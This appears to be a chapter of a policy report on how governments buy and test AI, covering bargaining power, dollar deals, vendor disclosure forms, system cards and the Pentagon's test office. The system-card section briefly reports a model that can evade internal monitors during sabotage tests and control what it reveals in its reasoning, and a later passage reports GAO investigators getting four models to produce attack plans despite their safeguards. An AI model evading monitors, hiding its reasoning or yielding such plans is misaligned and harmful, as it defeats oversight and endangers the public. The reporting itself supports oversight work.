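The NSA used a procedure for extending a product's rating to new versions. This is reasonable for ordinary software when engineers can list what they changed and check what it affects. But retraining an AI model can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended, so a good result for the old version is weaker evidence about the new one.

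A government is a small customer for general-purpose AI, as it was for operating systems. The success of C2 suggests that it can still get protections that are cheap and useful to other customers, such as a log of everything an AI system does with a user's files. A safeguard that only the military wants may fare more like the labels of class B1. Governments mostly buy AI models as commercial products, so a safety rule that exempted such products, as the Ada mandate did, would cover almost none of them.

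DEC's buyers would have had to accept old hardware to get better security. AI buyers should face a less severe trade-off, because companies can often add safeguards to their newest model. But if a safeguard made the model refuse legitimate work, officials might waive the requirement as they did in the 1980s, since waivers depend more on the buyer's priorities than on the technology.

The Orange Book's evaluators also checked a precise rule, that nobody could read a file without the right clearance. No equally precise rule exists for whether a model gives sound advice, so nothing like an A1 proof is available for that. But some AI requirements are about access to files. If ordinary software outside the model decides which files it receives, the model can't reveal the files that software withholds, and evaluators can examine the software much as they did in the 1980s.

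## How much bargaining power does a government have over a frontier AI company?

A frontier AI company sells general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. Even the US government now provides very little of the largest frontier companies' income. It has still paid almost nothing for their products, mainly because the companies wanted government users. Its legal powers can also hurt a company far more than losing a contract would. But neither advantage makes it easy to get a safety requirement into a contract.

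### From most of the chip market to a fraction of a percent

The US government once had this kind of influence over semiconductors and lost it. Federal purchases made up "the lion's share" of the early market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing*. FAB's *Foundations*, an online history, puts the federal share of American integrated circuits at nearly 100 percent in 1962, 72 percent in 1965 and 42 percent in 1972. These figures are rough, and the same history contradicts itself by saying that the Apollo programme used about 60 percent of the 1965 output but that the Minuteman II missile programme was the largest single buyer. By 2003 military uses made up about 0.3 percent of the market.

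Government orders helped create the commercial chip market, which later grew much larger than those orders. They made mass production worthwhile, and the price of a chip fell from $32 in 1961 to $1.25 in 1971 (FedTech, 2018), which makers of calculators and computers could afford.

Cohen, Leheny and colleagues explain that the Pentagon could steer chip technology in the 1960s and 1970s because it was a major buyer and paid premium prices for early access. It has since tried to regain some influence by pooling its orders, mostly without success. It needs many kinds of chip in small numbers, and according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), even raising an order from 10,000 units to 100,000 is not enough to give it that influence.

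The government was the first big customer for chips and paid more than anyone else would. AI companies already had a mass market when the large government contracts arrived, and the government pays them less than other customers do. The government therefore starts with roughly the bargaining position that it had with chipmakers only after several decades.

### A $200 million contract and a $17 billion quarter

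In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each. These awards would give the government the most bargaining power if it spent the full amount with each company in a single year.

Anthropic's revenue is the best documented, because the company filed to go public in October 2026. It took in $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, or about $2.3 billion at an annual rate. By February 2026 the annual figure was $14 billion, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). An updated filing gave $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The Pentagon's share at that rate is:

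$200 million ÷ ($17 billion × 4) = 0.3 percent

The table's figures for the other three companies are older and come from Alphabet's annual results, a statement by OpenAI's finance chief, and a Bloomberg report on xAI.

| Company and period | Revenue at an annual rate | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | 8.6% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion | 1.4% |
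| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.3% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | Over $20 billion | Under 1% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent), 2025 | Over $400 billion | Under 0.05% |
| xAI, third quarter of 2025 | $0.4 billion | 47% |

When the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, it promised a noticeable part of the company's income. Fifteen months later, Anthropic was earning $200 million about every 26 hours. The award was large only for xAI, but SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and has much bigger government contracts to protect.

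The $200 million understates the Pentagon's importance, because defence contractors also buy AI for their Pentagon work. In March 2026 Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of that year's revenue depended on work for the Pentagon, according to The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. For example, $500 million would be 1.5 percent of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year. A customer of that size still matters to a vendor, since only about 250 customers brought Anthropic $10 million or more in the year to September.

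A company's response to a financial threat also depends on how much it needs the money and what else it wants. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public-benefit purpose. Such a company may turn down money to keep a term it cares about, even if the term restricts the government's use of AI without making it safer.

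### How a one-dollar price builds lock-in

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier examples gets an AI assistant for $1 a year. During that year its staff learn to use the assistant, its engineers connect it to the case files, and its security office approves the whole arrangement. Repeating this work for another vendor's product would cost $400,000. If the agency expects to use an assistant for two more years, the most it will pay to stay is:

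Highest acceptable yearly price = rival's yearly price + (switching cost ÷ remaining years)

The current vendor can therefore charge up to $200,000 a year more than an equally good rival. It can instead, for example, refuse a safety test that is worth $200,000 a year to the agency.

A vendor that expects to profit from renewals can afford to give the first year away, and competition pushes it to do so. The agency may lose no money overall, because what it saves in the first year roughly equals what it overpays later. The same doesn't hold for safety, because vendors don't compete on safety terms at the start unless the agency asks for them.

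Microsoft made the government a similar offer in 2021, when President Biden called technology executives to the White House after a series of cyberattacks. The company promised $150 million in technical services to improve federal security. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft's consultants installed its more expensive security products in agencies, free for a limited time. Former employees said Microsoft knew that switching would then be costly and cumbersome, so agencies would have to pay the higher subscription. Microsoft said its only aim was to respond to an urgent government request.

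Both accounts could be true, because an upgrade can make an agency more secure and more dependent on its supplier. The agencies did need better protection, but when the free period ended, they would have had to remove working security software to bargain seriously over the price.

### What followed the dollar deals

The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, negotiates government-wide prices with technology companies under a programme called OneGov. In August 2025, it announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1 for one year (GSA, 2025). Anthropic matched the price within days, and Google then charged 47 cents, according to Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026).

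In the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, a GSA spokesperson says the normal federal price for ChatGPT Enterprise had been $191 per user per year. Under OpenAI's offer, an agency with 1,000 users therefore paid $1 instead of $191,000. OpenAI described the offer as "essentially no cost" in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025).

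OpenAI's dollar price ended on 30 September 2026. Anthropic's ended a month later, after an extension, and Google's was due to run until mid-November. OpenAI now charges by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and GSA negotiated a 50 percent discount for 27 months with no minimum order or spending commitment. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports a 40 percent discount for Anthropic's models, also without a minimum. GSA's AI platform for agencies, USAi, also stopped being free in September, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies* (Will, 2026).

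Whether this is a steep increase depends on use. At half price, an agency reaches the old $191 per user when each person uses about $32 worth of tokens a month at list prices. Somebody who asks a few questions a day may cost much less. But software agents that work for hours without supervision can use far more tokens than a person typing questions, and a discount on usage doesn't cap the bill the way a subscription does.

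The deals look more like free trials than a way to lock agencies in. GSA's Laura Stanton said agencies had wanted to try the technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". Agencies could try three vendors almost for free, and they can now leave OpenAI or Anthropic without breaking a spending commitment. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), the OpenAI agreement also includes price protection, data on how much agencies use the product, and a review after one year.

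The amount a typical agency would have to spend on retraining and rebuilding to change vendors is not well documented. It probably varies a lot, because replacing a model built into other software takes much more work than replacing a chatbot in a browser window. Lockheed Martin began replacing Anthropic's models within days of the government's order against Anthropic in early 2026. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that the design software company Figma, which had built features for federal customers on Anthropic's Claude, warned investors that its government sales could suffer if it failed to find a suitable replacement.

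GSA says its AI deals saved about $1.4 billion. Token Runner notes that the agency calculated this against list prices and that nobody has audited the figure. A discounted licence would count as a saving under this method even if the agency would never have bought it at full price.

### What governments have besides money

The one-dollar price is evidence that AI companies want something from governments other than immediate revenue. Having the government as a customer may reassure banks and hospitals that a product is trustworthy. Millions of government employees also get used to the product, which may lead to paid contracts later. The prestige is probably worth most to a company that doesn't have it yet, so this source of bargaining power is likely to shrink once every major vendor can name federal customers.

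Only a government can offer classified work. Anthropic says it was the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks, where it has supported the military since June 2024. *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026), an Axios article, cites insiders who said exclusion could cost the company tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. They also thought rival models might need months to come close to Anthropic's for warfare, and a senior official admitted to Axios that competing models were "just behind". Classified work therefore makes the government and the company depend on each other, at least until a second vendor is approved and working on the same networks.

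Having four vendors under contract gives the government more bargaining power. A gap of a few months matters little to an office that writes reports, though it could matter to a commander in the middle of a war. But having several vendors helps the government get a safety term only if at least one of them will accept it. If all four refuse to disclose how they trained their models, the government can't get the information by threatening to switch.

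A government's fallback is an open-weight model, which anyone can run because its developer publishes the trained parameters. The government can run the model on its own computers, test it for as long as it likes, and keep the version it tested. The developer can't raise the price or withdraw it. But open-weight models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones, and many come from Chinese companies, which makes them awkward for a defence ministry. The government would also have to do the safety work it now expects from a vendor. Its threat to switch to an open-weight model is therefore believable for routine tasks, but less so for the hardest ones.

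The government's greatest strength comes from its powers as a state. When it excluded Anthropic in early 2026 in a dispute over permitted uses, it also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened Anthropic's business with every defence contractor. Rao estimated that contractors who read the label broadly might cut their spending with Anthropic by 50 to 100 percent, and that the company could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. That loss would be at least ten times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract. Rao was arguing for a court order at the time, so the estimate may be too high.

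The US government can restrict an AI company's exports, which no private customer can do, however much it spends. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company disabled them for all its customers to comply, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions.

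But these powers are poorly suited to negotiating a contract. An official who wants a vendor's test results for a benefits chatbot can hardly threaten to shut the company down. The powers can also hurt the government's own contractors, and companies can challenge them in court. Judges have so far disagreed about the supply-chain label, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Despite these powers, Anthropic's revenue grew thirteenfold in the first nine months of 2026, though it might have grown faster without them.

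### Smaller buyers

Smaller governments have far less bargaining power, judging by a rough calculation of the revenue they would bring a vendor. GSA says its AI deals cover about 3.5 million federal employees. At $191 each, they would bring in $669 million a year, about 1 percent of Anthropic's current annual revenue rate. The UK's civil service, with roughly 550,000 people, would bring in $105 million, or 0.15 percent. A city with 10,000 employees would bring in $1.9 million, and Anthropic has more than 1,900 customers that spend at least $1 million.

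The UK has signed memoranda of understanding with several AI companies, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The companies agreed to look for uses of AI in public services with the government and to work with its AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced models. The memoranda are not legally binding, so a company can stop cooperating without breaking a contract. They suggest that a medium-sized government can get cooperation without offering money, in this case by offering technical expertise that companies find useful. A government without such an institute would have less to offer.

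American cities have tried acting together. San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023. Its member governments share standard documents, including a form for vendors to describe their AI systems. A vendor that ignores one city's form may fill it out when hundreds of agencies send the same one, because it can reuse its answers.

Cities can also use a larger buyer's deal. State, local and tribal governments may buy ChatGPT at the federal discount, which few of them could have negotiated alone. The same arrangement could extend a safety term to thousands of small buyers. Pooling purchases may also work better for AI than it did for chips, since a vendor can give the same test report to every customer but has to manufacture each special chip.

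### Why a discount is easier to get than a safeguard

A discount for the government costs a vendor money only on its government sales, while a safety requirement can also affect its sales to everyone else. Suppose the government asks for a safeguard that the vendor would build into its main product, where it would slightly annoy other customers. At Anthropic's current revenue, losing 0.3 percent of those customers' spending would cost the company as much as a $200 million contract brings in. The vendor would do better to refuse, or to build a separate version for the government if that were cheap enough.

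A government has more bargaining power over some safety terms than others. Extra tests and activity logs for one customer are cheap, so even a small buyer might get them. Details of how a company trained its model are harder to get, because they could help competitors if they leaked. A single government's purchases are probably not enough to secure changes to how the model behaves for all customers, although a government could require those changes by law.

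What officials ask for also matters. A low price is easy to announce, and GSA's press releases feature the savings prominently, while a leak prevented by testing doesn't appear in any budget. In August 2025 three companies wanted federal users badly enough to give their products away for a year. The government could have offered to pay the normal price in return for more testing or disclosure. At $191 per user, an agency of 1,000 people would have had up to $191,000 to bargain with.

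## What can buyers find out about an AI system before they buy it?

Buyers can usually learn what a vendor intends its AI system to do. For a frontier model, they can also read a long account of how it behaved in the developer's own tests. They rarely learn what data the developer used to train a system, or how often the system will be wrong in their own work. Vendors withhold some of this information and don't have the rest, but officials also often fail to ask for it or can't judge the answers.

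### Thirty-nine completed forms

The most detailed evidence comes from the AI FactSheet, the GovAI Coalition's standard form for vendors. It has 23 open-ended questions about matters such as the system's purpose, training data and performance, and more than 300 public bodies have used it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific detail), then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

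Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods", and another wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images". In ten more forms, vendors named the kind of data, such as old permit files from city governments, but rarely explained where the data came from or whom they covered.

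Vendors' reporting on performance was worse. Twenty-one forms contained no results, although most of these mentioned some measure, such as accuracy. No form got the top score, which required both results and a description of the testing. One of the more candid vendors reported that its office chatbot had reached 79.5 percent precision against a target of 90 percent, but a buyer would still need to know which questions the vendor had tested it on.

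Several vendors answered the performance question with business benefits. One reported a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time, which may be useful to an agency but doesn't measure how many mistakes the reports contain. Others promised to "revolutionize government operations". When invited to describe their responsible AI strategy on the form, many vendors left the field blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was in progress.

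Kuehnert and colleagues don't accuse the vendors of bad faith. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable catalogue, so vendors have good reason to treat the form as an advertisement. They might tell a serious customer more in private. But these vendors had all chosen to deal with a coalition that promotes responsible AI, and vendors that stay away may disclose even less.

Officials wanted different things from the forms. A finance specialist in a small city didn't care how a system worked as long as it solved the problem, while an AI manager in a larger city was always thinking about training data. Many officials relied on security certificates as a sign that a company was well run, but no comparable certificates exist for bias or model behavior. The coalition mainly checks that vendors have answered every question. Some officials used vague answers as a starting point for further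 questions, which Kuehnert and colleagues consider the best use of the form. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone.

### AI that arrives without a formal purchase

A form helps only if the buyer sends it to the vendor. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, when cities were only starting to write rules for AI. They concluded that cities acquire most AI without a formal competition. They based this on the interviews, not on a count of purchases, and their sample leaned towards large cities that they reached through personal contacts.

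The employees described several ways that cities acquire AI tools. Staff can buy a cheap tool with a city purchasing card, sign up for a free one or accept a donation. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. A city can also "piggyback" on another government's contract, often without renegotiating the terms. Vendors also add AI features to software a city already uses. One city stopped paying for Zoom because its AI note-taker made staff uncomfortable, but employees elsewhere struggled to switch off AI features in office software they couldn't do without.

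A free transcription tool can pass residents' private information to its vendor, as one IT director feared after a colleague used one. Yet cities exempt small purchases from review, assuming that low-priced products carry little risk. That assumption is reasonable for simple goods like pencils, but not for software that handles private information.

*AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) reports similar gaps. In one city, a vendor used cameras and AI to study parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood. The project covered a single square, so it cost too little to trigger the full procurement process. An official elsewhere said a welfare system escaped review because nobody had set out to buy AI, even though AI determined the order in which caseworkers saw claims.

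### Plausible answers

Zick and colleagues talked to officials in Canada, Brazil and Singapore, whose governments had used AI checklists for longer than most. Some agencies didn't know the checklists existed. One official said the question their office heard most often was whether a system was risky enough to need the extra review. Some governments had expert units that could help, but the units had to work to persuade agencies to consult them, even when agencies bought only a few AI systems a year.

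An official who uses a checklist could still accept a bad answer. Canada's directive on automated decisions requires tests for unintended bias in the data. Suppose a vendor sells software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, and reports that it is right 80 percent of the time for both black and white defendants. That is 200 mistakes per 1,000 defendants in each group.

| Kind of mistake | Black defendants | White defendants |
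|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rated high risk | 150 | 50 |
| Wrongly rated low risk | 50 | 150 |

The vendor's figure is accurate, and an official without statistical training might well accept it as proof that the software is fair. An expert would ask for separate figures for the two kinds of mistake.

Zick and colleagues also had a Harvard research group look for ways to comply with the text of a World Economic Forum checklist while defeating its purpose. Most of these involved reading a requirement narrowly. For instance, a vendor could avoid explaining its model by claiming it was too complex, when a simpler model might be just as accurate. The exercise did not measure how often vendors use these tactics.

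The American cities also struggled to judge vendors' performance figures. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for their R-squared value, a measure of how closely predictions match the data, but didn't know what value would be good enough. Vendors measured performance on their own private datasets, so cities could hardly compare the results. In one chatbot purchase, nobody raised the risk of false answers. When a vendor kept its system behind a paywall, cities had to sign a contract before they could use it. One city later wanted to check whether its gunshot detector was working, but staff had to invent their own measures because the vendor provided neither results nor advice.

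### What a buyer learns from a system card

The developers of frontier models publish much more than the typical FactSheet vendor. When they release a model, they usually include a system card, which describes its capabilities, safety tests and known weaknesses. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discloses that the model can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage, and that it is better than its predecessor at controlling what it reveals in its written reasoning.

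Some of the results would be useful to a benefits agency. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a letter from a claimant. In OpenAI's tests, the model resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks and its predecessor resisted 96.23 percent, so about two attacks per thousand succeeded instead of 38. But OpenAI generated the attacks with the same automated approach it used in training, so the model may do worse against a person who tries a new kind of attack.

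The agency can't work out its own error rate from the card. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark from difficult cases and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It also ran these tests without the extra safeguards in its products, so the product may be safer than the scores suggest. But connecting the model to case files creates risks that OpenAI could not have tested. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticises most system cards for covering only the model and not the rest of the system, including login controls and activity logs. An agency needs to know about those parts to prevent leaks.

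System cards are as vague about training data as most of the FactSheets. OpenAI's card has one sentence about the data, which describes the datasets as diverse and mentions filtering to reduce personal information. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic published a lengthy card for Claude Fable 5 but did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods.

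A buyer also has to check that the card describes the product on offer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model that the company sells with two levels of safeguards. Developers also revise their cards. OpenAI corrected some health results 19 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 two days after publication. Among other changes, it rewrote its description of one safeguard, which now passes certain requests to a different model. Correcting errors is better than leaving them in place, but an agency that approved a product on the first day would have relied on a description that was soon out of date.

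The cards published for frontier models are more thorough than most. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards, the shorter documents that accompany many AI models, and found that technical topics appeared in over 90 percent of them, but safety-critical topics often appeared in fewer than half. Of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, 498 had a card of some kind, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes the quality of these cards as highly uneven.

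*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The drop probably overstates the decline in transparency, because the index added new questions and new companies that year. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored above average. Perhaps business customers get more information because they insist on it, although these companies may differ in other ways.

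### Does a system card bind the vendor?

A system card describes a model, but it does not by itself oblige the vendor to keep the model as described. A vendor that knowingly gave a government false figures could face a lawsuit, as Bollinger Shipyards did over its hull calculations. If the card was accurate when the vendor published it but the model later changed, the buyer would generally need a contract term to rely on.

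OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) now requires federal agencies outside national security to request at least four things when they buy a large language model: the vendor's acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to send feedback, and a model, system or data card. It also tells agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment. This can force a vendor to hand over a card, but it doesn't commit the vendor to the test results in it.

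Frontier developers already publish most of these documents for all their customers, so an agency that requests only the minimum learns largely what the vendor has chosen to disclose. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of bias tests. But OMB wants those requests to focus on truthfulness and political neutrality, the subject of its memo, which leaves out much of what an agency worried about leaks would want to know.

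### Trade secrets and resellers

City employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors often cited intellectual property when they refused basic requests. Some refused to give accuracy figures for different demographic groups, or to say whether they would train their models on the city's data. Neither answer seems to contain anything a competitor could copy. Vendors have a better case for protecting training methods and the detailed instructions they write for a model.

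Vendors also worry about public records laws, which let competitors request documents a government holds. One vendor employee told Kuehnert and colleagues that the company's answers "could get right into your competitor's hands", but also thought that companies that shared more got better opportunities. The federal law exempts trade secrets, and many state laws have similar exceptions, but a small company without lawyers may not want to depend on them. Eight of the nine vendor employees in the study worked for companies with at most 50 people.

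Vendors are more willing to share secret information when few people will see it and they badly want the result of the evaluation. In the 1980s, computer companies gave the NSA's evaluators their source code and complete designs in order to get a security rating. OMB now tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as a model's trained parameters.

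Sometimes the vendor doesn't have the information. Many companies that sell AI to cities build their products on another company's model and have no access to its training data. Several people suggested adding standard answers for the most common models to the FactSheet. The same problem arises when an agency buys through a reseller or an integrator. OMB acknowledges that what the agency can learn then depends on whether the original developer is willing to cooperate. The agency can require disclosure in its contract with the reseller, but the reseller may be unable to comply.

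### Do buyers fail to ask?

A shortage of government staff who know what to ask may limit buyers more than vendor secrecy does. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that some federal officials struggled to get data scientists and other experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. GAO reviewed 13 purchases at four agencies, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. GAO found that in some cases companies had introduced AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. An agency in that position is unlikely to have safety questions ready.

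Contracts also suggest that governments ask for little. In *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists analysed more than 1,000 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classified 77 percent of the provisions as boilerplate, 5.3 percent as dealing with transparency and 2.4 percent as dealing with fairness and accountability. These percentages are hard to interpret, since a contract may need only one well-written clause on a subject. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue that public bodies rarely specify how staff should be able to question or override an AI system, which leaves the decision to suppliers. The paper offers no data of its own.

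The FactSheets fit neither explanation well. The coalition asked for the information in writing and still got blanks and slogans. If the companies in the interviews are typical, most of the vendors were small firms looking for customers, with little power over a city. More likely, they gave poor answers because doing so had no consequences, since the coalition checked whether the form was complete but not whether the answers were good.

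In the cities, knowing what to ask helped most when someone could also refuse to buy. One vendor told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Her city required an AI review before any purchase and treated that answer as unacceptable, so she didn't buy the product. Reviewers in other cities got equally poor answers but had no authority to stop the purchase, and many purchases went ahead.

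With frontier models, vendor power matters more than staff training. Better-trained staff would get more out of a system card, but they couldn't make the developer reveal its training data, and one city's business is too small to persuade it to. Staff could still measure how the model performs on their own work. If the benefits agency tried an assistant on 200 typical letters from its files and found ten wrong answers, it could estimate the true error rate at roughly 3 to 9 percent, which it could not learn from any system card.

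## Who tests the AI that governments buy?

A benefits agency can learn how often an assistant makes mistakes in ordinary work by trying it on 200 letters, but the trial won't show how the assistant would respond to a skilled attacker or behave after the vendor's next update. Few agencies have the staff to test for these things, so most depend on tests run by others. Vendors run most of those tests, and the independent testers who know most about the models usually have no power to stop a purchase.

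| Tester | What it can examine | Can it stop a purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Everything, including training data and unreleased versions | Yes, by not selling the model |
| The buying agency | The finished product, and whatever else the vendor hands over | Yes, by refusing to buy |
| The Pentagon's operational test office | Plans and results for the weapon programmes on its list | No, but it reports to the Defense Secretary and Congress |
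| A government AI institute | Public models, and whatever else vendors agree to provide | No |
| An outside evaluator | The same | No |
| GAO | Agencies' records, and products it can obtain itself | No |

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in saying that safety claims about AI rely entirely on tests by the developers or by assessors they chose. Dille's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026) reports, for example, that in November 2026 GAO investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for attacks despite the models' safeguards. All four developers had won Pentagon awards the year before. But GAO audits agencies and advises Congress, so it can't make a buyer stop using a model.

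### The Pentagon cuts its test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The director reports directly to the Defense Secretary and Congress, which gives the office some independence from the services whose weapons it judges.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, 2025). Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to field the best systems quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) adds that he expected to save $300 million a year.

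The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order. The number of programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 to 173, according to a letter from members of Congress to Hegseth (published by Senator Warren's office, 2026). That is about two programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly six afterwards. The ratios are rough because they exclude military staff and include administrators.

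GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the remaining 173 programmes. The officials who assess individual programmes said they now had more programmes to cover, or had some in fields they didn't know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They told GAO that soldiers were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. These officials may be inclined to see the worst because they had just lost many of their colleagues, but nobody can count the missed faults until the weapons have been in use for some time.

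The expected savings are small next to what a failed purchase can cost. The Army spent $1.5 billion on its augmented-reality headset, which equals five years of those savings. However, DOT&E had its full staff for most of that programme, so a well-staffed test office doesn't guarantee that the military will stop a bad purchase.

Unlike in the 1990s, the office's verdicts may also be kept from the public. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. A month later, Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) described the Pentagon as ending public reports. The members of Congress pointed out that the law requires an unclassified version whenever the annual report is classified or otherwise restricted.

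It is unclear how much of the military's AI the office would have tested even at full strength. By law, operational testing covers weapons, equipment and munitions for use in combat, so a chatbot that drafts memos would probably never be on the office's list. A model that helps select targets might be, but programmes on faster purchasing routes are often left off. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which is meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. The office's officials told GAO they feared the services might choose that route to avoid tests.

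### Late tests and continuous tests

Reformers have a good argument that traditional weapons testing suits software badly. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), which Congress requested, explains that the Pentagon divides testing into developmental tests, which compare a system with its written requirements, and operational tests, which check whether it does what its users need under realistic conditions. For the benefits agency, a developmental test might check that every answer cites a regulation, and an operational test might check whether staff using the assistant send out correct letters.

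The Pentagon builds these tests around the purchase of a new system. The Board objected that people still learn a great deal about a system's performance after the formal tests end. It wanted testing to continue through training and operations, and methods for testing new technologies such as AI to develop alongside those technologies.

This argument applies especially well to AI models because they change so often. Suppose the agency's assistant gets 10 of 200 letters wrong in March, and then 18 of a fresh batch of 200 wrong after the vendor updates the model in June. The error rate appears to have risen from 5 to 9 percent, but a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in nine even if the update had changed nothing. If the agency tested 1,000 letters each time and found 50 and then 90 errors, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Continuous testing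 can detect a change that a single acceptance test would miss, but the agency needs a large supply of letters with known correct answers, and staff to mark the results after every update.

Section 805 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2026 would have created an "alternative test and evaluation pathway". Programmes normally have defined testing requirements and milestones from the start. The pathway would have replaced these with a looser process that relied substantially on companies to test their own products. Toh and Gledhill object that it would also have blurred the line between developmental and operational tests. They argue this would have made it harder for the armed services to tell whether an early failure was a setback the developer could overcome or a sign that the idea didn't work.

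The Defense Science Board's argument supports only half of this proposal. The Board wanted more frequent testing, but it also listed a trained test workforce among the four things the Pentagon needed to achieve it. In a December 2025 audit that the members of Congress cite in their letter, GAO also favoured rapid, repeated tests, but it found that the policies for most weapons spending largely failed to involve testers early. Government staff can still choose the tests and interpret the results when a programme tests continuously, and such a programme probably needs more of those staff than one that tests once.

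Section 805 was a Senate proposal, so it shows what its supporters wanted, not necessarily what the Pentagon must do. Section 904, which Congress did enact, favours independent testing. It requires the Defense Secretary to request enough money each year for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, including outside research support. The members of Congress wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon was not complying. The next year's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still before Congress in December. A January 2026 Pentagon memo had called for faster adoption of AI, which leaves less time for tests of either kind.

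### Government AI institutes

The US and UK governments both have institutes that test frontier models. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that CAISSI worked on with the company Scale AI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help with either useful or harmful work. CAISSI chose the subject, and Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models. The models typically got half of them right, and the best got about 67 percent. The researchers were more surprised that models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question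 might be dangerous, and that they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. This makes the results more trustworthy than scores on a widely published test, but buyers can't inspect the questions and have to trust Scale and CAISSI. Scale sells testing services and hopes to build similar tests in other fields, so it has a commercial interest in persuading governments that they need such tests.

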